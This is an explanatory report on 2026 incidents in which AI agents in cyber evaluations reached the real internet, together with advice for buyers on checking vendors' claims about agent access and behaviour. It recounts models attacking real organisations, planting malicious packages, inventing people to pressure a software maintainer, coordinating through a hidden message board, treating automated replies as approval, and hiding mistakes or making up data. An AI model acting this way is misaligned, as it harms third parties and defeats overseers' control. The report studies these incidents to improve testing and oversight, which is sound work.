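After OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, commentators disagreed about whether the models had acted on their own. In ITPro's *The OpenAI and Anthropic containment breaches are a bit spooky*, Jane McCallion wrote that AI has no consciousness, agency or will, and that the agents "were doing what they had been directed to do". Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, said in an Associated Press report carried by WTOP that people had decided to switch off the safeguards and that the system had followed its prompt.

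There is a good case for this view. People chose the goal, supplied the tools and removed the filters, and nobody has shown that the models pursued any aim other than finishing the task. Even the notes that one agent reportedly left for later versions of itself may have an ordinary explanation, since developers can set up agents to update a file of notes as they work.

OpenAI (2026) describes an incident that closely fits this view. Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, asked the models to find hidden information in a simulated network and told them they had no internet access. But Irregular had connected the environment to the internet by mistake, and the fictional target's name happened to match a real domain. A model broke into the real website, apparently taking it for part of the exercise.

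Cools also worried that talk of AI acting on its own deflects criticism from the company. Some commentators suspected a publicity stunt, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

On the other side, OpenAI said that its models had gone to "extreme lengths" to reach a narrow testing goal and had found ways onto the internet without human direction. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. A system that takes a step because it helps with an assigned task is not necessarily following instructions, just as an employee who burgles a competitor to meet a sales target is not.

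### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The best evidence for that side is a test that the AI Security Institute (AISI) ran between 25 and 28 July. AISI asked agents to break into a cyber range, a simulated network built for practice, and retrieve a hidden piece of data. It ran the exercise 122 times, using seven models and two ranges. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, all on the live internet and directed at real people and organisations.

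| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, and no agent tried to break out of the test environment.

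AISI had made this behaviour easier by giving the agents internet access so they could download tools, and by switching off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous activity. The prompt named the networks to attack and some systems to leave alone, but OpenAI notes that nobody told the agents how they could use the internet. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, described AISI rather than the models as the attacker, writing that it had "accidentally attacked other companies" (Willison, 2026).

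Still, the instructions and tools can't be the whole explanation, because Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs, Sol in 3%, and the other five models in none. The other five may have been better behaved, or just less able. The runs also weren't independent, since one agent left public messages that later agents found and used, and Sol reused a credential that another company's agent had left exposed. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so 21% is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would take such actions elsewhere.

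The two sides are partly answering different questions. AISI agrees that the agents were trying to complete the task it had set, which supports the view that they had no goals of their own. It also says it never instructed them to deceive anyone, which counts against the claim that they did nothing beyond their instructions. The second finding matters more to a security team, because the maintainer would have faced the same fake reviewers whether or not the agents had goals of their own.

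Neither finding determines who is to blame. Chan and colleagues share the concern of critics who call AI agency a myth that hides human responsibility. But they say people can be responsible for a system that acts without detailed direction, just as employers can be liable for harm done by someone they hired carelessly.

### What agency consists of

Chan and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree and name four characteristics that increase it, especially in combination. In their example, a person using a search engine for a literature review types the queries, chooses the papers and writes the notes, while a more agentic system does all of this when given only the topic.

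Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use four dimensions of their own, each with levels from 0 to 5. The two schemes overlap roughly as follows.

| Component | In Chan and colleagues | In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel |
|---|---|---|
| Acting as if to achieve a particular objective | Goal-directedness | Goal complexity |
| Making decisions that build on one another over many steps | Long-term planning | Goal complexity |
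| Affecting the world without a human in between | Directness of impact | Autonomy and efficacy |
| Reaching a goal without being told how | Underspecification | Autonomy |
| Working across many kinds of task | Not included | Generality |

A system can have some of these components without the others. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but Chan and colleagues don't count them as agents, because the robots stay within the factory and affect only the product they are making.

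The schemes also differ on systems that only converse with users. Chan and colleagues count advice as having no direct impact if a person decides whether to act on it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's "efficacy" includes effects that occur through people's actions, so they rate ChatGPT-3.5, an early chatbot without tools, 2 for efficacy. They also rate it 2 for autonomy and 3 for both goal complexity and generality. They rate Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools one level higher on everything except generality.

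Both models are old, and the levels are judgements rather than measurements. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are still right that, in general, a model's profile can change greatly once someone gives it tools, memory or a new environment.

### Reading the tool list and the code

The easiest test is to list every tool the system can use. For each one, the buyer needs to know what it does, what the account it uses can access, and whether a person has to approve its use. Products that look alike can differ greatly on these points. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a financial adviser that recommends trades with one that can carry out trades worth millions.

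A complete list of a system's tools can disprove "it cannot take actions" in a few minutes, but it gives little idea of what the system will do with them. AISI had given its agents internet access but did not anticipate that they would use it to approach real people.

The scaffold's code shows more, such as whether the system really waits for a person. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) rated ten applications by reading their code without running it. All ten were built on AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents. Three researchers scored each application's autonomy as lower, middle or higher on five attributes, then agreed on a final rating. The table also gives Fleiss' kappa, which measures how well their separate scores matched, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

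| Attribute | What the highest rating means | Applications with that rating | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Can run code, and so do almost anything software can do | 8 of 10 | 0.30 |
| Environment | Can reach the internet and the machine it runs on | 7 of 10 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | No limit on how long its agents keep working together | 3 of 10 | 0.67 |
| Human involvement | Never consults the user | 7 of 10 | 0.65 |
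| Observability | Keeps no logs | 0 of 10 | 0.47 |

Overall agreement was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues call substantial. Agreement was lowest for actions, partly because developers can add their own tools that aren't listed in the framework's settings. Actions are probably the attribute buyers most want to know about.

The code can also show that a system with "a human in the loop" has less human oversight than the phrase implies. AutoGen has a setting that makes an agent ask a person for input after every step, but if the developer has also supplied an automatic reply, the agent may continue after a delay when nobody answers. In two of the applications, one sub-agent consulted a person and the others did not, yet the vendors could truthfully have told a customer that a human was in the loop.

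Ten applications are too few to say much about agents in general. Reading code also can't reveal behaviour that appears only when the system runs. Buyers of commercial products need the vendor's permission to see the code, though they can ask the vendor what happens when a request for approval gets no reply.

### Measuring goal-directedness

Testers have to run a system to find out how it pursues a goal. An agent that fails may lack the necessary ability, or it may not make full use of an ability it has. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by measuring the relevant abilities first.

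In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of three, four or five blocks. It doesn't know their heights and can only take inaccurate measurements, so it should measure each block several times. In a separate task, the researchers ask the model only to estimate a block's height. From its errors there, they simulate the towers it would build if it measured just as carefully in the full task. They then calculate:

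goal-directedness = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the average height of the towers the model builds, R₀ is the average for blocks chosen at random, and R* is the average the model could reach if it fully used its abilities. A score of 1 means full use, and 0 means no better than random.

Suppose random towers average 15 cm and a model measures well enough to reach 17 cm. If its towers average 16 cm, it scores 0.5. A model that measures badly and could reach only 16 cm would score 1 for the same towers. The score therefore reflects the share of its ability that a model uses, regardless of how much ability it has.

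Everitt and colleagues also asked models to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a harder version, the model had to build the towers while the program replaced about one action in five with a random one and sometimes inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks.

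Most of the models were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall a little short when they had to gather information. The models often took too few measurements when measuring was only part of a larger task. Prompting them to try harder helped only somewhat, and each model's scores were fairly consistent across tasks.

A low score on this test shouldn't reassure a security team, because the models scored low through carelessness rather than restraint, and a careless agent with access to payments can do a lot of damage. A high score doesn't show that a system has its own goals, since the researchers supplied the goal.

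The results are also from early 2025 and exclude models that reason at length before acting, because those models often made up the program's replies. Today's agents may well score higher, but the method would still work on them if testers could measure the separate abilities a task needs.

### Changing the goal or blocking the usual route

Psychologists distinguish habits from goal-directed behaviour partly by whether the behaviour changes when the goal loses its value. Testers can run a similar test on an agent by changing its goal and keeping its tools the same. If the agent's steps change to suit the new goal, it is choosing them for their results. If it repeats the old steps, it is closer to a fixed script, and the buyer can predict most of its behaviour from a list of those steps.

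Another method is to block the usual route to the goal. Everitt and colleagues had a model build a tower of 15 blocks that collapsed at a certain height. The model could give up or start again, and they counted starting again as a sign of goal-directedness. A third outcome is the interesting one for a security test, where the agent gets round the obstacle in a way nobody approved. The test should also include an acceptable way out, such as reporting that the task can't be done, and the testers should record how often the agent takes it.

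AISI's July exercise accidentally blocked the permitted route in a number of runs, when a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the intended scope. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards rule-breaking, and Anthropic's exercise with no permitted solution supports this view. But a blocked route was not the only cause, because in some of AISI's runs the agent went out of bounds even though it had what it needed to solve the task as intended.

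### GPT-6 Astra in a simulation

AISI later tested for the same kind of behaviour deliberately, in a simulation where no agent could reach a live system, and again switched off the cyber classifiers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports how often each model completed a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that other people rely on) against software outside the scope of the exercise.

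| Model | Runs with a completed attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | None |

These percentages would match 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs each. If those were the counts, chance would be unlikely to explain the gap between Astra and Sol, but GPT-5.5 could still have a true attack rate of about 6% despite making no attacks in 48 runs.

AISI then narrowed the instructions, limiting the exercise to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. This matters for the July dispute because a gap in the instructions could no longer explain the attacks.

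Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which neither older model ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. So a log might show a request and a reply even though no person had decided anything.

The main weakness of the test is that Astra may have detected signs of a simulation and behaved differently because of them. The 29.2% could therefore be too high or too low for real use. AISI thinks the model might attempt such attacks outside a simulation, but OpenAI's standard safeguards, which AISI had switched off, are designed to block them.

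OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. At Astra's launch, OpenAI said that Sol "went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time", compared with 0% for Astra, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Both results could be accurate, since OpenAI and AISI used different tests, and a model trained to respect limits in one kind of situation may not respect them in others. A few days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

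It is also not clear that more capable models always behave worse. In a separate analysis of its cyber tests, AISI found that every model tried to cheat some of the time, but the rate did not clearly rise or fall with capability. It concluded that training has a large effect. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about why newer models did better. It could be because training improved or because the models detected that they were being tested.

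AISI has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to Astra, on a harder hacking exercise, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The model solved the exercise in all 12 attempts. This result measures capability, so it doesn't show whether the newer model follows its instructions better than Astra did.

### "Only a chatbot"

An online shop might buy a customer-service assistant that can look up orders, issue refunds and send email, and that the vendor describes as "only a chatbot". If the vendor means that the assistant cannot take actions, the shop can tell from this list of functions, without an experiment, that the claim is false. The vendor may instead mean that the assistant has no will, which may be true but does not change the financial effect of the refunds it issues.

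The assistant would probably score about 3 for autonomy on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, since it does most of its work alone and needs a supervisor for some decisions. Their efficacy scale fits it less well, because it distinguishes effects that pass through people from effects on physical objects, and a refund is neither. Chan and colleagues' "directness of impact" is clearer here, because money leaves the account without a person acting in between.

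The shop starts with the tool list. The assistant can refund up to £50 without approval and send emails from the shop's address to anyone. It only needs to email the customer it is dealing with, so the shop can restrict the email tool to the address on the order.

The shop then asks what happens when the assistant requests approval for a larger refund. The vendor's engineer checks the code and finds that if no supervisor answers within ten minutes, the software replies "use your best judgement". The engineer added this so that customers wouldn't have to wait. At night, when no supervisor is working, no person approves these refunds. The shop has the vendor change the code so that the refund isn't made if no supervisor answers.

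Next, the shop tests the assistant in a copy of its systems with fake customers and money. When testers ask only whether a parcel has arrived, the assistant looks up the delivery record and answers correctly 95% of the time. When a customer complains that a parcel is missing, it checks the record before offering a refund only 60% of the time. The assistant is able to check the record but often doesn't, which is the kind of gap Everitt and colleagues measured. The shop can have the software look up the record automatically before every refund.

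The testers also change the assistant's goal for one set of runs. Its standing instructions are to settle complaints in a single conversation. The testers instead tell it to keep refunds low, without changing the refund policy. If it starts telling customers that they aren't entitled to refunds the policy promises them, the shop has learned that a careless line in the instructions could lead the assistant to mislead people.

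Finally, they block the usual way of getting a refund approved. A customer is owed £120 and no supervisor is available. The assistant should explain that someone will reply in the morning, but it might instead issue three refunds of £40 or email the finance department in the supervisor's name. The shop has to write down beforehand that the assistant must wait for approval and must not pose as anyone else. Otherwise, the vendor could argue that the assistant was only following its instruction to settle the complaint.

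By the rule of three, 300 independent runs in which the assistant waits properly would not rule out about one incident a day if the shop had 100 such customers daily. A limit of £50 per order in the payment system would prevent the split refunds however the assistant behaved. The shop would therefore do better to use most of its 300 runs to test what the assistant writes to customers, which a spending limit can't control.

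## Incidents in which systems did what they were said to be unable to do

A statement that an AI system has no internet access is useful only if someone has cut the connection. In 2026 several developers found that models they had described as isolated had reached the internet and broken into other organisations' computers. The most important details in each case are what someone had said about the system, what it did, who noticed the difference, and how long that took.

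### Anthropic and Irregular

The clearest example involves Anthropic and Irregular, the company that also ran OpenAI's misconfigured test. Anthropic told its Claude models in their prompts that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic found six break-ins among 141,006 runs, affecting three organisations, and disclosed them on 30 July 2026. The earliest dated from April.

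Each exercise was a capture-the-flag challenge, and none of the prompts limited where the model could look. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target. The model took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In September, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, details missing from the July post.

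In a fifth run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, a public library of Python software. The package stayed there for about an hour, and fifteen real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used the company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

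Nobody noticed the April break-in for about three months. The two victims Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected anything. PyPI's security systems had removed the malicious package automatically, but Anthropic learned what its model had done only by reading its own transcripts. It started looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face, and found all three incidents by the next day. It told Irregular and the victims on 27 July.

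In the fourth incident, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems, also in an exercise that Irregular built. Anthropic's first search missed this incident, and the company discovered it only in August.

### An assumption neither company checked

Anthropic blames both a "misunderstanding" with its partner and a "misconfiguration". A misunderstanding suggests that the two companies had different ideas about whether the machines should be connected, whereas a misconfiguration would mean that both wanted them kept offline and someone got a setting wrong. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published on 14 August, says the access was unintentional but defends controlled internet access as sometimes necessary for a realistic test. An engineer may therefore have left on a connection that another exercise needed, though neither company has said so.

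Under either explanation, Anthropic described a network to its models, Irregular ran the tests on its own network, and neither company made sure that the description matched the network. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped, and that both companies could have read the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Irregular plans a clearer process for agreeing with customers on each exercise's setup and assumptions.

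This could happen between two competent companies. A developer that hires security specialists may assume that they have sealed the network, while the specialists may assume that the developer knows how the exercise works, and each may take the other's silence as confirmation.

Anthropic was generally paying attention to security at the time. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that began in early April, the same month as the earliest of the three incidents disclosed in July. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and set its own computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. But the effort missed evaluations, especially those run on other companies' machines. For these, Anthropic had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

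The false statement may also have affected what the models did. Exercises like these often include realistic details, so a model that has been told it has no internet access has some reason to treat a real website as part of the simulation. Anthropic now asks its partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open, and it doesn't give the model a reason to think that whatever it reaches is simulated.

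### Irregular's account and its critics

Irregular's account focuses on the name that the fictional target shared with a real company. Irregular says its engineers usually check that invented names are not in use, but that this domain was not widely known and they missed it through "human oversight" (meaning a mistake). It adds that new websites can appear after a test is designed.

In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objects that these are three different explanations and that only one can be right. The first two seem compatible, since people are more likely to miss an obscure domain. But he is right that it matters whether the domain already existed. If it did, Irregular's proposal to recheck names before each run would have helped only if the new check was better than the old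 one. The domain's registration date would probably show whether it already existed, but neither company has named it.

The name is also secondary, because a model on a sealed network could not have reached the real company, whatever its name. A shared name did not cause the PyPI incident or the one in which the model scanned 9,000 targets. Irregular says little about why the machines had internet access.

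The two companies' accounts also conflict. Irregular writes that the issue came from a single evaluation scenario, while Anthropic says each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. Irregular may have meant only the incident with the shared name, but if so, it has not explained the other two.

Woodward's most serious complaint is that an outsider could not disprove anything in the post. Irregular gave no total number of incidents and no deadlines for its improvements. The Record contrasts this with the AI Security Institute's report on its own July tests, which named the models, counted their unsanctioned actions and said when staff had detected them.

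Some of the criticism is less fair. The Record says Irregular did not state whether anyone had notified the victims, but Irregular's post, at least in its current form, says twice that they were told. The Record also suggests that Irregular contradicted itself by calling manual review insufficient and then promising more of it. Irregular had also called manual review necessary, which is consistent with promising more.

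Irregular also reasonably points out that the problem was hard to spot. These tests consist of attacks, so their logs are full of activity that ordinary security software would flag. Models attacked real systems in fewer than one in 10,000 of the advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. This explains why Irregular missed the attacks, but not why it missed the open connection, which it could have found before the first run without searching any logs.

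### OpenAI and Hugging Face

When OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, it still described its tests as running in "a highly isolated environment". A week later it added that the environment had not given the models direct internet access. This was accurate, but the models could install software through an internal service that could reach the internet. A security team told that a system has no direct access needs to ask what it can reach indirectly.

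OpenAI had several chances to discover that the isolation had failed. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and Axios reported the alert of 27 June.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reach the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July response did not know about the message board |
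| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the message board | On-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by the agents brought down the internal software service | The security team removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the service, and testing resumed |
| 8 July | Agents regained internet access and rebuilt the message board | OpenAI did not recognise what was happening until 19–20 July |
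| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, then disclosed it on 16 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI investigated and linked its models to Hugging Face the next day |

Hugging Face announced the intrusion four days before OpenAI discovered, on 20 July, that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not which model was behind the agent, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The agents had first accessed the internet without authorisation on 26 May, about eight weeks before OpenAI's discovery.

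*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that two employees had e-mailed top executives months earlier to say that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that testing had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees are anonymous, but the reporters saw the messages.

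### A security matter or misalignment

OpenAI's staff knew about different parts of the incident, partly because they had classified it differently. In early July the security team fixed two problems, a broken service and exposed credentials, but did not yet understand that agents meant to work separately were cooperating. This cooperation was a sign of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended. Someone at OpenAI had seen the message board in May, but the people who decided in July that testing could resume did not know about it.

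OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident primarily as a security issue because the agents had compromised a whole platform. It concluded only later that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

Treating an event as a security matter helps outsiders, because security teams are used to notifying victims and software suppliers. OpenAI told Hugging Face about its models' role and reported the flaws in the internal software to the company that makes that software. But security teams usually rank events by the damage they cause, so they may give little attention to a model that breaks its limits harmlessly. On 28 July OpenAI said it had found nothing else as severe, but it also disclosed that its models had used accounts on four other services. By the end of September, Frenkel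 and colleagues had counted about a dozen incidents involving OpenAI's systems. In some, the systems tried to break into organisations, including the websites of American government agencies. In others, they hid mistakes or made up data, which would not normally trigger a security alert.

OpenAI has since written clearer rules about which teams must respond and who can stop a test. Its monitoring system now alerts both researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule might have required the on-call staff who received the June alert to stop the evaluation, but only if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe.

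### New assurances after the incidents

Developers explained the incidents with further statements about what their models would do, and some of those statements also turned out to be wrong. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. It said the models had believed the real systems were part of the simulation, and it was somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped once it recognised a real target.

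Anthropic then tested this explanation by rerunning the models from various points in the transcripts, sometimes after changing the evidence they saw. The research model usually went on with the attack when it continued from the same points, so stopping may have been luck. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when Anthropic made it clearer that the internet was real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often after Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

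Anthropic now says that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, and that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they had written. It still finds no sign that the models had any aim beyond the exercises.

In July the company also said that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked this behaviour. It later tested two of these safeguards on the three incidents. The cyber classifiers from one public model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three, and the classifiers that block dangerous actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two. The July claim was therefore right about the cyber classifiers but too broad if it also covered the other classifiers.

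OpenAI similarly claims that its present monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. However, OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitor better at spotting such behaviour. If the present system includes those improvements, its success on this incident is weaker evidence of how it would do on the next one. An independent test would use incidents that the monitor's designers had not seen. Irregular said on 14 August that it had "no active issues today", although its audit was still under way.

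### Sorting the cases by cause

The incidents at Irregular came from an unchecked assumption. OpenAI and Meta disclosed similar cases after Anthropic did, and all three named Irregular as the tester. OpenAI's case was the break-in at a website that shared a fictional target's name. OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that the exercises were "intended to be isolated from the internet". Meta disclosed that one of its models had breached a company during an Irregular test. Several companies had relied on the same tester's setup, and Irregular says that the incident with the shared name involved several of its customers, so these cases are not independent evidence about how often developers make such mistakes.

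The Hugging Face attack started in OpenAI's own environment, so ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of 'misconfigurations'* overstates Irregular's role when it says that every incident revealed by then involved the firm. The attack also had a different cause, a mistaken belief about what the agents could do. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox, but its agents found previously unknown flaws. They also shared discoveries through a message board, which OpenAI says let them achieve far more than any one agent could. If OpenAI had tested the sandbox against one agent at a time, even a thorough test could have missed what the agents could do together.

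The difficulty of the exercise may also have contributed. It had 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the Hugging Face incident. A sandbox that contains a model working on tasks it can solve may fail to do so when the model is stuck.

Checking a sandbox's settings is not enough to correct a mistaken belief about what a model can do. Anthropic now recommends that its partners ask the model they are about to test to escape from the sandbox, with people watching closely and ideally with a second sandbox around the first. This tests the sandbox against the model it will have to contain. Because evaluations can involve thousands of runs, Anthropic suggests testing at length before starting any of them.

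None of these incidents clearly resulted from a changed configuration alone, though Irregular raises the possibility when it mentions new domains. OpenAI's later experiments suggest that configuration can matter a great deal. When OpenAI repeated the exercise with the standing instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases. An assurance based on ChatGPT's behaviour could therefore be accurate for customers but badly wrong about the same model in an internal test.

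Some cases fit none of these categories. The AI Security Institute deliberately gave its agents internet access in July, so it was right about what they could reach but misjudged their propensity, or what they would do with that access. Frenkel and colleagues write that Google has also revealed that its AI escaped a test environment and attacked outside systems, but they do not give the cause. They say the same of Anthropic's models, but those models did not need to escape because the connection was already open.

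### How often assurances hold

A collection of incidents can't show how often statements such as "this model has no internet access" are true, because nobody writes a report when a sandbox works. Developers also found many of these cases by searching for them after 21 July, and a company that never searched its transcripts would have no incidents to disclose.

The number of break-ins can also be far lower than the number of false assurances. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 exercises and describes all of them as sealed, but 10 are open by mistake. It runs each exercise 500 times, and in the open ones the model attacks an outside system once in every 10,000 runs. If the runs are independent, there is about a 61% chance of no attacks, even though 10 of the 100 assurances were false.

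Anthropic's own checks suggest that this is a practical problem. When it reviewed recent internal tests of unreleased models, it found various faults in how it had set up its sandboxes. Models had used some of these faults without compromising any outside system, so a count of break-ins would have missed these cases.

Incident reports may also mislead readers about when the trouble started. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the Hugging Face attack, but only for the week of 7 to 13 July, so their assignment excluded the warning signs from May.

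These cases are also a poor guide to how often assurances about commercial products hold. Most come from tests in which developers or their partners told a model to attack something and switched off safeguards that customers normally have, which could make the failure rate higher than in ordinary use. On the other hand, the developers had kept transcripts that they could search months later. A company that did not log its assistant's network traffic might never learn that the same assurance had failed.

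## Checks that need no outside evaluator

A company can check for itself whether an assistant on its own network can reach the internet, even if no independent evaluator has tested the product. It can also check most other claims about access to systems it runs. For claims about what a model can do or tends to do, the company often needs the developer's cooperation, or has to rely on the developer's reasons for telling the truth.

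### Blocking the connection and testing the block

The simplest way to deal with a claim about access is to enforce it through permissions. If a vendor says that its assistant never deletes files, the buyer can give the assistant a read-only account, then log in to that account and try to delete a test file. If the attempt fails, the buyer depends much less on the vendor's claim being right.

"It has no internet access" takes more work, because data can leave by several routes. For an assistant that runs on the buyer's own machine, an administrator could take these steps:

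1. Block all outgoing connections except those to destinations the assistant needs. The rule should be on the network's firewall, where the assistant's account can't change it.
2. Set up a small server outside the company that records every connection it receives.
3. From the assistant's machine and account, try to reach that server by its name and by its numerical address, using several kinds of traffic. Every attempt should fail.
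4. Repeat the attempts from a computer that is allowed to use the internet. These should succeed. If they don't, the earlier attempts may have failed only because the server was down.
5. From the assistant's machine, look up an invented name in a domain that the outside server manages. Even when a firewall blocks web traffic, the company's own name server may pass the lookup on, and an attacker can hide data in the name.
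6. Ask each permitted service to fetch something from the outside server.
7. Put a marked document containing an image link to the outside server in the archive, ask the assistant to show it in the chat window, and see whether the employee's browser contacts the server.
8. Run these tests every day and after every change, with an alert if any connection succeeds.

Step 6 is easy to forget. OpenAI's test environment might have passed step 3 in July 2026, because its models' route to the internet ran through an internal service.

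If all these tests pass, the routes that the administrator tried were closed at the time. An opening that lasts an hour between two daily tests could go unnoticed unless the firewall keeps logs. The tests can't rule out an unknown flaw in the firewall or show whether the model could find one. They also don't cover how the assistant uses its permitted connections.

The buyer can check much less when the assistant runs on the vendor's machines. The buyer can ask the assistant to open an outside page, but the model may refuse even if it is able to open it. The buyer can limit the data it hands over, for example by connecting one mail folder instead of the whole archive, but it can't see what the vendor's machines do with that data.

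The buyer can likewise enforce part of the claim that an assistant acts only on instructions. It can stop timers and incoming messages from starting the assistant, and set its own payment system to require a person's approval for each refund. The assistant may still use its remaining permissions to do things nobody asked for.

### Proving that a test took place

Firewalls do not help verify a claim such as "our model scored 90% on this test". A developer could invent the score, or test one model and sell another. Researchers have proposed two technical ways to prevent this.

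In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) use zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove the result of a calculation without revealing the secret numbers in it. Here those numbers are the model's weights, which are adjusted during training and determine how the model responds.

The developer first converts the model into a fixed list of arithmetic operations. Software uses this list to produce a large key for making proofs and a small one for checking them. The developer then runs the model on the test questions and records the answers. For each answer, it makes a proof that a model with a particular hash, a short code computed from the weights, gave that answer to that question. Different weights would almost certainly give a different hash, but nobody can work out the weights from the hash.

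The developer publishes the proofs with the score, and anyone who has the small key can check them. A customer who later doubts which model is answering can send back one of its answers and ask for a proof that a model with the same hash produced it. If the vendor secretly used a cheaper model for 5% of its answers, challenging 60 answers at random would have about a 95% chance of catching it.

The main obstacle is the computing time and storage needed to make the proofs. A proof for a simple regression took 0.1 seconds to make. For nanoGPT, a tiny language model with about 250,000 weights, making a proof took 46 minutes and required a 219-gigabyte key, although checking it took less than three seconds. That proof covered a single token (a word or part of one). Proving an answer of 100 tokens would take more than three days on one machine, though several machines could share the work. A bank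 might therefore use the method for a small credit-scoring model, but in 2024 South and colleagues did not consider it usable for the most advanced models.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) relies on secure hardware. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner should be unable to read or change. The chip can sign a record of which software the enclave is running.

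Their method has three steps:

1. If the model is too large, the developer compresses it inside an enclave, which records the hashes of the original and the compressed version.
2. The developer loads the encrypted model into an enclave, and whoever wrote the test loads the encrypted questions and scoring program. The enclave runs the test and signs an attestation linking the score to the hashes of the model and the test, which then goes into a public log.
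3. When a customer sends a request, an enclave checks that the model it has loaded matches the log, and returns the answer with another attestation.

Neither side has to show the other its secrets, so the developer can't train the model on the questions beforehand. The third step also settles whether the tested version is the one the customer is using. Without it, customers have to rely on the developer's labels. It would also catch honest mistakes, such as releasing the wrong version.

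Schnabl and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion weights, about 32,000 times as many as nanoGPT. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

| Set-up | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave on an ordinary processor | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Ordinary processor, same number of cores | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| Graphics processor (GPU), the usual hardware for AI | $0.12 | 202 |

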